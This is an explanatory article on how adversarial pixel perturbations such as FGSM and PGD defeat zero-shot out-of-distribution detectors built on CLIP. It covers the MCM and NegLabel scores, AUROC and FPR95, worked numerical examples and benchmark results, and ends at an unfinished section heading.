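# Adversarial vulnerability of zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with pretrained vision-language models

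## What zero-shot out-of-distribution detection is and what an attack on it does

Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an image shows one of the classes on a user's list or something else, using only the class names and a pretrained model that relates images to text. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trains the detector on pictures of those classes. Most work uses CLIP, an image–text model that OpenAI released in 2021. Detectors built on CLIP do well on ordinary photographs, and they take little effort to set up because one downloaded model can be used for any number of tasks. They do badly when someone computes a small change to the pixels to change the detector's decision.

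Most of the direct measurements of that failure come from *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) and *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023). Much of the remaining evidence is about classification accuracy under attack, which is a different quantity because a perturbation might make a model mistake a pug for a boxer while the detector still correctly labels the picture as a pet.

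The running example here is a pet-breed recogniser, a task that researchers also use, often testing on the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset of pet photographs. The builder downloads CLIP, lists a few dozen breed names and writes code that returns the best-matching name for each photograph. If a user uploads a picture of a lorry, the recogniser still returns the closest breed, such as "boxer", because it has no option to answer "none of these". An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch such images. It computes a detection score for each image and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold. An in-distribution (ID) image shows one of the listed breeds, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, such as the lorry, shows none of them.

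### How CLIP turns class names into a classifier

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector of several hundred numbers and a text encoder that turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step compared every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text in the batch, then adjusted the encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the billion or so mismatched ones.

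Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by both lengths, so only direction matters. After training, the vectors for a photograph of a pug and the words "a photo of a pug" should point in roughly the same direction.

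Classification then needs no further training. The builder puts each breed name into a sentence such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet," adding "a type of pet" because "boxer" alone could also mean an athlete. The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the predicted breed is the one whose sentence is closest to the photograph by cosine similarity. A softmax exponentiates each scaled similarity and divides each result by their total, giving shares that add up to 1. Radford and colleagues note that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier from a description of the classes. Their best model matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 had trained on.

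The shares add up to 1 however poor the matches are, which is why the lorry is classified as a boxer. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a tree that CLIP classifies as a bird.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

The term "out-of-distribution" predates image–text models and originally meant different from the training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) posed the problem as predicting whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition suits a network trained only on pets, because a picture of a lorry is unlike anything in its training set.

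The older definition doesn't work for CLIP. To build the training set, Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The set almost certainly includes photographs of lorries, probably many. Under that definition, a photograph of a lorry would be in-distribution, and there would be no basis for the pet recogniser to reject it.

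Ming and colleagues therefore define ID and OOD relative to the classes the user has listed, not the pretraining data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same definition. If the user adds "lorry" to the list of breeds, the same photograph becomes ID without any change to CLIP's weights. The detector also cannot rely on OOD images being unfamiliar to CLIP. CLIP may place the lorry precisely, close to the text "a photo of a lorry", and the detector still has to reject it when "lorry" is not on the list.

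The difficulty of detection depends on the image. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses the established distinction between far-OOD images, which differ from the listed classes in both content and appearance, and near-OOD images, which come from closely related classes. For the pet recogniser, a lorry is far-OOD and a wolf is near-OOD.

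Detectors also differ in the text they use. Some have only the ID names. Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), from Ming and colleagues, takes the largest softmax share over the breeds as its score. A pug should match one breed much better than the rest, while a lorry should match all of them about equally badly. Such a detector never compares the lorry with the word "lorry". Other detectors do have names for things outside the task. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the OOD classes as extra labels. This makes the lorry easy to detect, but it assumes that the builder knows in advance which OOD classes will appear, which Miyai and colleagues call infeasible for real applications. Later methods find names in other ways. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a text generator on top of CLIP that proposes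 candidate unknown names for each test image. The survey also covers NegLabel, which searches a large vocabulary for words that lie far from the ID names, and EOE, which asks a language model to suggest names.

### Threshold, AUROC and FPR95

A score becomes a verdict only once someone has chosen a threshold. The usual rule, which Ming and colleagues follow, sets it so that 95% of ID images pass. (Applying the rule takes some real ID images, even if computing the scores does not.)

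Suppose the detector scores twenty pet photographs. Eighteen score above 0.70, one scores 0.50 and one scores 0.20. A threshold of 0.50 accepts nineteen of the twenty, or 95%. The detector then scores five OOD images at 0.10 (the lorry), 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60. Real MCM scores often cover a much narrower range than these invented ones.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass this threshold, so lower is better. Here only the image at 0.60 passes, so FPR95 is 20%.

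AUROC, which uses no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% means chance. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The eighteen high-scoring pets score higher than the OOD image in all 90 of their pairs, the pet at 0.50 does so in four and the pet at 0.20 in two, so the AUROC is 96%.

The table shows what happens to both measures when an attacker raises the scores of OOD images and leaves the pets alone.

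| What the attacker does | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 20% |
| Raises the lorry from 0.10 to 0.60 | 94% | 40% |
| Raises all five OOD images above every pet | 0% | 100% |

Moving the lorry alone doubles FPR95 but barely changes AUROC, because AUROC averages over all pairs while FPR95 depends on which images cross one threshold. The bottom row shows how AUROC can fall below chance, which is the 50% that a detector would get if it scored pets and lorries alike. A strong enough attack reverses the order, so the detector scores the lorries as more pet-like than the pets.

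### How an attacker changes the score

Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values in 8 bits each, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any one of these values. At ε = 8/255, each value may change by at most eight levels, which is hard to see on most photographs. But the attacker may change every value at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 of them.

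To choose the direction of each change, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score rises or falls as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses only the gradient's sign, moving every value by the full ε in a single step, in whichever direction shifts the score as the attacker wants. FGSM is designed for speed and, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, does not aim for the smallest perturbation that would succeed.

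Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For a detection score S the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t \pm \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big)$$

where x_t is the image after t steps, α is the step size and ∇ₓS is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The projection Π_ε pulls any value that has drifted more than ε from the original back to the limit. The plus sign raises the score and so makes a lorry look like a pet; the minus sign makes a pug look like a stranger. With a single step of size α = ε, this is FGSM again.

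Textbook versions of both attacks follow the gradient of a classifier's training loss, and Fort replaced that loss with the detection score. He calls his attack FGSM but repeats the step many times. An attacker who lacks the list of class names has to follow the gradient of some other quantity, such as the distance between the image's vector and its starting point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack as a maximisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that does the most damage. PGD searches for this perturbation but isn't guaranteed to find it. A successful attack therefore proves that a detector is vulnerable at that budget, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. However, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many random starting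 points ended at very similar values, and conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Computing the perturbation requires gradients, which require a model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the target model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and hopes it also works on the target. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that white-box access is close to the normal situation for models like CLIP, because few organisations train models at this scale and they publish the weights on sites such as Hugging Face. Download counts there show which models are popular, so an attacker can often guess which one a system uses.

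### The two directions

An attack can make an ID image look OOD, so that the detector rejects a valid input, or make an OOD image look ID, so that the detector accepts an input it should reject. Inkawhich and colleagues call the first error a silent false negative and the second a silent false positive.

Whether an attacker wants OOD images to look ID or ID images to look OOD depends on what the system does with the images it rejects. A pet insurer might pay small claims automatically when the photograph shows an insured breed and send all other claims to a clerk. A fraudster with no pet would want an OOD image to look ID, so that the claim is paid without review. A saboteur would want ID images to look OOD, so that the clerk is overloaded with honest claims. By contrast, on a sales site that scans adverts for banned breeds and ignores images of anything else, a seller hiding a banned dog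 would want its photograph to look OOD. Miyai and colleagues mention driving, where a car should hand control back to the driver when it meets something unfamiliar. Making OOD images look ID there would suppress the warning, and making ID images look OOD would trigger unnecessary handovers.

AUROC and FPR95 as defined above suit attacks on OOD images, but attacks on ID images need different metrics. For these, Inkawhich and colleagues report FNR95, the share of attacked images that fall below the 95% threshold, and an AUROC that compares clean ID images with attacked ones. A high value of this AUROC means the attack worked.

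### A perturbed lorry is still a lorry

The perturbation doesn't change the right answer, because whether an image is OOD depends on what it shows. An image of a lorry whose pixel values have each moved by a few levels still shows a lorry, so a detector that now accepts it is wrong. Likewise, a perturbed pug is still a pug, and rejecting it is an error even though someone has tampered with the file.

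The perturbed pug has been tampered with, but it is still in-distribution because the definition depends on class names. The older definition left the status of such images open, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) describes it as "not clear" whether adversarial examples count as out-of-distribution. Detecting tampering is a separate task with its own detectors, some of which also use CLIP, as in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026).

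Adversarial perturbations also differ from other variation in images because they are, as Goodfellow and colleagues put it, "small but intentionally worst-case". An attacker chooses every change so that the effects on the score add up, whereas random noise of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its effects largely cancel. Inkawhich and colleagues tested random noise at their full perturbation budget as a control and found that it had very little effect.

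Natural shifts in style also differ from attacks, because they aren't chosen to defeat the detector. A pug may appear in a drawing or a blurred photograph, and the survey by Miyai and colleagues describes a test setting, full-spectrum OOD detection, in which such images still count as ID. Radford and colleagues found CLIP's zero-shot classifiers much more robust to such shifts than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. But a drawing differs from any photograph by far more than 8/255 at most pixels, so it falls outside the set of images that a worst-case test searches. Good results on drawings therefore put no limit on what an attacker can do to a photograph. Random noise within the budget is in the set being searched, so the worst case is at least as bad as the noise and may be much worse.

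## Mathematical analysis of how a perturbation moves an image–text score

A zero-shot detector built on CLIP computes its score from one image vector and a set of text vectors. The text vectors depend only on the words the builder chose, so an attacker who can change just the pixels can move only the image vector. Algebra gives the exact change in score for any movement of that vector, but only an estimate of how far a small pixel change can move it, because that depends on the trained encoder.

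### The scores

Write v for the image vector and t_1, …, t_K for the text vectors of the K ID names, with every vector scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity between the image and name i is then the dot product s_i = v · t_i. The MCM score of Ming and colleagues is the largest softmax share:

$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}} = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ divides each similarity before the exponential, so a lower temperature amplifies small differences between similarities and a higher one shrinks them. Ming and colleagues use τ = 1 and report similar detection results for values from 0.5 to 100.

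Detectors that also have words for things outside the task need a second set of text vectors, u_1, …, u_M, with similarities n_j = v · u_j. Fort and colleagues took one softmax over both lists and scored the image by the total share that goes to the ID names:

$$S_{\mathrm{share}} = \frac{\sum_{i} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

In his later attack paper, Fort writes the score as the best ID-word similarity minus the best OOD-word similarity:

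$$S_{\mathrm{diff}} = \max_i s_i - \max_j n_j$$

He describes this as the 2021 construction, although the 2021 formula is the sum of shares. At low temperatures the two nearly agree, because

$$\tau \ln\frac{S_{\mathrm{share}}}{1-S_{\mathrm{share}}} = \tau \ln \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau} - \tau \ln \sum_j e^{n_j/\tau}$$

and each term on the right exceeds the largest similarity in its list by at most τ times the logarithm of the list's length. The left-hand side rises whenever the share rises, so it ranks images in the same order and has the same AUROC.

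*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents NegLabel, which uses the same share formula. Its extra words are the 10,000 nouns and adjectives in the lexical database WordNet whose text vectors lie farthest from those of the ID names. NegLabel splits these words into 100 groups, computes the share for each group at τ = 0.01 and averages the results.

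Two other designs change what the detector compares. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) adds learnable "no" prompts and a second text encoder, trained to represent that an image does not match a class name. It then separates ID from OOD images with two rules that need no threshold. CLIPN requires extra training, but Miyai and colleagues still count such methods as zero-shot if they use no ID images. *GL-MCM* (2023) matches the class names against local parts of the image as well as the whole.

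### MCM at temperature 1 is almost linear

Dividing the top and bottom of the MCM formula by the largest exponential gives, at τ = 1, one over the sum of e^(−g_j), where g_j is the gap between the largest similarity and similarity j. Ming and colleagues observe that CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the gaps rarely exceed 0.2. For gaps this small, e^(−g) is close to 1 − g. Writing s_max for the largest similarity and s̄ for the mean over the K names, the sum is about K(1 − (s_max − s̄)), and so

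$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\right)$$

The score therefore depends on how far the image's similarity to the best-matching name exceeds its average similarity over all K names. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the score unchanged, even in the exact formula. An attacker who wants an OOD image accepted has to raise its similarity to one name, which can be any of the K, relative to the rest.

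The approximation also helps interpret real thresholds. If no gap exceeds 0.2, the score lies between 1/K and about 1.22/K. With 100 ImageNet classes as the ID set, Ming and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.011, which corresponds to the best name leading the average by about 0.10. An OOD image with a lead of 0.05 would score about 0.0105, and increasing its lead by another 0.05 would get it accepted. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues give typical similarities of 0.3 for matching image–text pairs and 0.1 for mismatched ones.

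### A worked example

Suppose the pet recogniser knows only three breeds and receives a photograph of a lorry. The similarities are 0.21 for "boxer" and 0.20 and 0.19 for the other two breeds. The MCM score at τ = 1 and its approximation are both 0.337. This is below the threshold of 0.345, so the detector rejects the lorry.

An attacker then raises the boxer similarity by 0.05, to 0.26, and leaves the other two unchanged. Its lead over the mean grows from 0.010 to 0.043, an increase of less than 0.05 because the mean rises too. MCM rises to 0.348, and the detector accepts the lorry as a pet.

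Suppose the detector now has two negative labels, "lorry" (similarity 0.24) and "road" (0.22), and the attack leaves these similarities unchanged too. The table shows how the same change of 0.05 affects each score.

| Score | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, τ = 1 | 0.337 | 0.348 |
| MCM, τ = 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.997 |
| Best ID word minus best negative label | −0.03 | 0.02 |
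| NegLabel share, τ = 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

The score in the NegLabel row jumps so much because the temperature is low. Dividing by 0.01 turns a shift of 0.05 into a factor of e⁵, about 148, in the boxer's exponential. With negative labels, the attacker has to beat the lorry's similarity to "lorry" instead of its average similarity to the breeds. Both the low temperature and the negative labels help on ordinary photographs, where a lorry scoring 0.06 is easy to tell from a pet scoring near 1. But both are applied only after the image encoder has produced v, so they change the score without limiting how far an attacker can move the image vector.

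Grouping changes this only slightly. Suppose one of NegLabel's 100 groups contains a word that fits the lorry very well, with similarity 0.30, while the two strongest words in every other group are still at 0.24 and 0.22. After the attack, the group with the well-fitting word gives a share of about 0.02 and the other 99 give 0.87 each. The average is 0.86, so the attacker doesn't have to beat the best-fitting word.

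Attacks in the other direction, which make the detector reject an ID image, differ more between scores. MCM gives a pug photograph with similarities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.19 a score of 0.357. Lowering "pug" by 0.04 and raising "boxer" by 0.04 reduces the score to 0.343, and the detector rejects the photograph. CLIP still matches the image best to "pug" and second best to another breed, so the attacker has only narrowed the gap between two breeds. NegLabel adds up the shares of all the ID names, which Jiang and colleagues chose partly so that confusion between similar classes, such as a husky and an Alaskan malamute, would not lower the score. To make NegLabel reject the pug, the attacker has to raise the similarities of negative labels to the level of the breeds, though there are 10,000 such labels to choose from.

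A low temperature can also make a detector look safer than it is. When the share is extremely close to 0 or 1, its gradient can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero, which stalls an attack that follows it. The attacker can instead follow the gradient of the difference score, which ranks images in almost the same order and doesn't flatten out in this way. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work that got around defences of this kind by approximating the hidden gradients.

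### What the theorems about natural images leave open

Ming and colleagues prove that softmax scaling helps, by comparing MCM with a plain detector that thresholds the largest similarity. Their motivation is that, with many class names, the largest similarities of ID and OOD images overlap, while an OOD image's similarities to the names are nearly uniform. They turn this second observation into an assumption. For every OOD image, the second-largest similarity s₂ exceeds the average of all the similarities except the largest by less than some constant δ. If λ is the MCM threshold and λ′ the plain one, the theorem applies to any temperature above

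$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)(\lambda' + \delta - s_2)}{K\lambda - 1}$$

and guarantees that MCM accepts no larger a share of OOD images than the plain detector does.

The proof uses the fact that if an image passes the MCM threshold, its largest similarity is well above its average similarity to the class names. The other names' similarities are only slightly below the second-largest, so the largest must also be well above the second-largest. It is then high enough to pass the plain threshold as well.

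Ming and colleagues checked the condition on the experiment with 100 ImageNet classes, which used plant photographs from iNaturalist as OOD images. They estimated λ′ ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03, s₂ ≈ 0.23 and λ ≈ 0.011, which gives T ≈ 0.65, below their temperature of 1. This check is sensitive to rounding, since a λ of 0.0106 would give T ≈ 1.05. The practical benefit of softmax scaling doesn't depend on the check, because scaling lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points in the same experiment.

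The theorem gives no protection against an attacker, for two reasons. First, its assumption describes naturally occurring OOD images, but an attacker can submit images that no natural distribution would produce. Second, its conclusion only compares MCM with the plain detector. If an attack gets every OOD image past the plain detector, the inequality holds even if MCM accepts them all too.

The worked example shows that an attack can succeed without breaking the assumption. Before the attack, the second-largest similarity is 0.20 and the average of the two lower ones is 0.195, a difference of 0.005. The attack doesn't change these figures because it moves only the largest similarity, which the assumption leaves out. A plain detector with a threshold of 0.25 would accept the attacked lorry, which scores 0.26, and MCM also accepts it, as the theorem allows.

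The analysis behind NegLabel has a similar limit. Jiang and colleagues assume that an image matches each negative label independently, with probability p₁ if it is ID and a higher probability p₂ if it is OOD. They show that the share of OOD images accepted as ID falls as the number of labels grows, but that extra labels do harm if p₁ exceeds p₂. An attacker who lowers an OOD image's similarity to the negative labels, or raises an ID image's, changes these probabilities for the attacked image.

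*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the text vector of a class name is a good prototype for the class, meaning the point to which its images should lie closest. The paper first finds the unit vectors that best classify a set of labelled images under a softmax loss. Each of these optimal prototypes is a weighted sum of image vectors, with positive weights on images of its own class and negative weights on the others, so it lies in the subspace that the image vectors span.

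A text vector may have a component outside that subspace, and no prototype inside it can match that component. If P(r) is the part of a text vector r that lies inside the subspace and w* is the optimal prototype, then

$$\|r - w^*\|^2 \ge 2\left(1 - \|P(r)\|\right)$$

and the full theorem adds this up over the classes. If P(r) has length 0.8, for instance, the text vector is at least 0.63 from the best prototype. Hu and colleagues call this mismatch the modality gap and argue that better prompts alone can't remove it.

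The bound is above zero only if the image vectors do not span the whole space. CLIP's ViT-B/16 model has 512-dimensional vectors, so 512 linearly independent image vectors are enough to make the bound zero. The theorem proves that a text vector's component outside the image subspace creates a gap, but whether real text vectors have such a component is an empirical question. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy clearly separated regions.

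The result matters to an attacker mostly because of the detector built on it. Hu and colleagues start from text vectors and adjust the prototypes as unlabelled test images arrive. They treat an image as ID when its NegLabel score is at least β, a cut-off between 0.5 and 1. If β were 0.85, the attacked lorry at 0.87 would help to update the pet prototypes, so one attack might affect the detector's decisions on later images. Their proof that the updates converge does not protect against this, because it compares the prototypes with CLIP's own soft predictions, which the attacker has already changed.

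### How a stable encoder bounds every score

None of these scores restricts the movement of the image vector, but restricting that movement would limit all of them. Let v′ be the image vector after the attack, again of length 1. For any text vector t of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|v' \cdot t - v \cdot t| = |(v' - v) \cdot t| \le \|v' - v\|$$

When a perturbation moves the image vector from v to v′, its similarity to any class name, negative label, "no" prompt or prototype learned from images changes by at most the distance moved, d = ‖v′ − v‖.

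The limit carries over to the scores. The best ID similarity and the best negative similarity can each change by at most d, so their difference changes by at most 2d. For MCM and NegLabel, the quantity to follow is the log-odds, ln(S/(1 − S)), which changes by at most 2d/τ. (For NegLabel this applies within each group.)

In the worked example, the log-odds of the lorry's MCM score is −0.678 and that of the threshold is −0.641. The log-odds must rise by 0.037 for the lorry to be accepted, so the image vector has to move by at least 0.0185, or about one degree. For NegLabel with an assumed threshold of 0.5, the log-odds has to rise from −2.72 to 0, but the temperature is 100 times lower, so the minimum distance is 0.0136. The distances below which an attack is ruled out are therefore similar for the two methods, although their scores in the table look very different.

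These are the smallest movements that could work, and a real attack usually needs larger ones. To raise one similarity without changing another, an attack must move v along the difference between the two text vectors. The lead of "boxer" over "pug" can change by at most d times ‖t_boxer − t_pug‖, which is small if CLIP gives the two breeds similar text vectors. If the text vectors of the three breed names have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.8, the attack in the example must move the image vector by at least 0.093, compared with 0.05 under the general inequality.

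NegLabel selects negative labels that are far from the ID names. This widens the natural margin an attacker has to close, but it also lengthens the differences between text vectors, so any given movement of v has a larger effect. Geometry alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

A stable encoder, one for which d stays small under every perturbation within the budget, is therefore sufficient for a robust detector. It isn't necessary, because the image vector could move a long way at right angles to all the text vectors without changing the scores. A few dozen breed names leave most of the 512 dimensions free for such movement, whereas 10,000 negative labels probably leave none. Adversarial fine-tuning tries to reduce d directly.

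### From pixels to the image vector

To first order, a change δ_p to pixel value p alters a score S by δ_p times the gradient of S with respect to that value, and the total effect is the sum over all values. The FGSM step makes this sum as large as the budget ε allows, and the largest change is then

$$\Delta S \approx \varepsilon \sum_{p} \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

or the budget times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive this estimate for a classifier's training loss, and the same argument works for any differentiable score. It is exact only for infinitesimally small changes. In their experiments, though, first-order predictions closely matched the damage that real attacks did.

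The estimate separates the effect of the detector's design from that of the encoder. By the chain rule, the gradient of S with respect to a pixel value is the dot product of two vectors. One is the gradient of S with respect to v, which depends on the class names, negative labels and temperature. The other is the derivative of v with respect to that pixel value, which depends only on the encoder. For MCM at τ = 1, the gradient with respect to v is roughly the best-matching class name's text vector minus the average text vector, divided by K. The factor 1/K makes the gradients tiny when there are many classes, but FGSM and PGD use only their signs, so this does not weaken the attack.

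When an image has many pixels, a small perturbation can shift the similarity even if the gradients are very small. A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 1/255, raising the similarity by 0.05 requires an average absolute gradient of about 0.000085 per value. At that gradient, changing one value from 0 to 1 would change the similarity by less than 0.0001 on average. With a budget of 8/255, the required average falls to about 0.00001.

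The number of pixels also matters because of how a network's weights are initialized. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain this with a single neuron connected to n input values. Its weights usually start out random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so that its output varies by about the same amount however many inputs it has. An attacker who changes each input by ε, matching the sign of its weight, adds up n contributions of about ε/√n each and so changes the output by about ε√n. Random noise of the same size changes it by only about ε. For an image with 150,528 values, the attack therefore changes the output about 388 times as much as noise does. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to n, but their argument did not account for the weights getting smaller as n grows.

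On this estimate, doubling both sides of an image doubles the possible change in the output. The proof covers many kinds of feedforward network, including convolutional ones, at the start of training. In experiments, the same growth appeared after ordinary training and after training on perturbed images, but it weakened and eventually disappeared with stronger regularisation, which penalises large gradients. The proof does not cover CLIP's vision transformers, which also have a different training objective, so applying the square-root rule to them is an extrapolation, though Fort finds that detectors are more robust at lower resolution.

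Researchers disagree about why dimension matters. Some theoretical work attributes the problem to the data, showing that robust classification gets harder with dimension if the data spread out evenly in all directions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images don't spread out this way, since neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, and they attribute the problem to the classifiers. Their explanation leaves more room to improve detection, because training can change a network's gradients but can't change the statistics of photographs.

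The attacker's search space can also have fewer dimensions than the image. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps images at 3 × 224² values and restricts the perturbation to smaller subspaces of varying dimension. In the simplest case, where an attacker may alter only one value in ten and the gradients are similar everywhere, the first-order estimate falls to a tenth of its value for the full image.

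All of these formulas depend on how far an attacker using the whole perturbation budget can move a trained CLIP encoder's image vector, but they don't determine that distance. The gradients at one image give a local estimate, and an attack gives a lower bound. An upper bound would have to hold for every perturbation in the budget, and the analysis of the scores doesn't provide one.

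## Benchmarks on natural images and random noise

Only a few researchers have measured how far an attack can move a trained encoder's image vector. Tests of detection on unaltered photographs are far more common. In those tests, larger encoders and broader pretraining improve the scores, though how much depends on the test images.

### The ImageNet test

Most papers use ImageNet-1k as the ID set, with its 1,000 class names and 50,000 validation photographs. The OOD images come from four collections: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and surface patterns from Textures. Textures supplies about 5,600 images and the others about 10,000 each. Papers usually report AUROC and FPR95 for each collection and the average of the four.

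Ming and colleagues ran MCM on this test with two sizes of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches. The smaller one, ViT-B/16, had an average AUROC of 90.77% and an FPR95 of 42.74%. The larger one, ViT-L/14, had 91.49% and 38.17%. The gain came mainly from the scene collections, such as Places, where FPR95 fell from 44.69% to 35.42%. On Textures, the larger model did slightly worse. Its classification accuracy on ImageNet was 73.28%, 6.27 points higher than the smaller model's.

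An OOD image can accidentally match any of the 1,000 class names, which helps explain why the detector accepted 38% of OOD images. Against the same four collections, the smaller model's FPR95 was 0.33% with 10 ImageNet classes as the ID set and 32.58% with 100. It was 1.70% with the 37 breeds of the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, an easy case because the detector only has to reject images such as lorries and landscapes.

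The benefit of broad pretraining is clearest in a comparison with ordinary image classifiers. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, tested four standard detection scores on two classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The best pairing of score and classifier averaged an AUROC of 87.81% and an FPR95 of 52.60%. A detector on CLIP ViT-B/16, which had no training on the task, averaged an AUROC of 92.62% and an FPR95 of 32.87%. This detector added an equal number of generic phrases, such as "an unrelated object", to the class names.

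Some images in the four collections belong to ImageNet classes, so a detector may be right to accept an image and still be marked wrong. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues which found that 59.5% of Places and 25.6% of Textures overlap with ImageNet's classes. Adaloglou and colleagues dropped Places from their main comparison for this reason and added NINCO, a set of 5,879 images from 64 classes with no overlap, which its creators checked by eye.

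### Near-OOD tests and the effect of scale

An older near-OOD test uses CIFAR-100, a set of low-resolution photographs in 100 classes, as the ID set and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as OOD. The two sets share no classes, but some are similar, such as pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and trucks in CIFAR-10. In 2021, Fort and colleagues raised the AUROC on this test from about 85% to about 96% with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of 14 million images, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Adaloglou and colleagues later applied the same kind of score to three fine-tuned models and got AUROCs between 91.3% and 97.9%. The largest CLIP model they tested, ViT-G, reached 94.2% with MCM and no fine-tuning.

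Adaloglou and colleagues also ran MCM with four sizes of CLIP encoder on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Encoder | Pretraining pairs | iNaturalist | SUN | Textures | ImageNet-O | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 400 million | 89.6 | 91.9 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 72.4 |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 91.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 81.5 | 78.5 |
| ViT-H | 2 billion | 90.5 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
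| ViT-G | 2 billion | 90.6 | 92.8 | 89.7 | 88.1 | 83.4 |

ViT-G has about 21 times as many parameters as ViT-B. It leads by about one point on iNaturalist and SUN, but by 8.6 points on ImageNet-O, which consists of ImageNet-21k images from outside the 1,000 classes, and by 10.9 points on NINCO. The gap was largest on the sets where the smaller model was weakest. ViT-G still accepts 71.3% of NINCO images at the 95% threshold. The two larger models also trained on a different and larger collection, so the table doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data.

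The choice of weights can matter more than model size. Ming and colleagues reported 94.61% on iNaturalist for the same method and ViT-B, five points above the figure in the table. Adaloglou and colleagues attribute the gap to Ming and colleagues' use of weights trained on different web data. If they are right, changing the training data changed the score five times as much as going from ViT-B to ViT-G did.

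Some sets that researchers describe as hard turn out to be easy. Ming and colleagues built ImageNet-20 from classes that resemble those of ImageNet-10, so that the detector must separate dogs from wolves, yet MCM reached an AUROC of 98.71% with ImageNet-10 as the ID set. With so few class names, even related classes are easy to separate. Papers also classify the same set differently. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) counts OpenImage-O as near-OOD, while *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as far-OOD.

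### Does a better classifier make a better detector?

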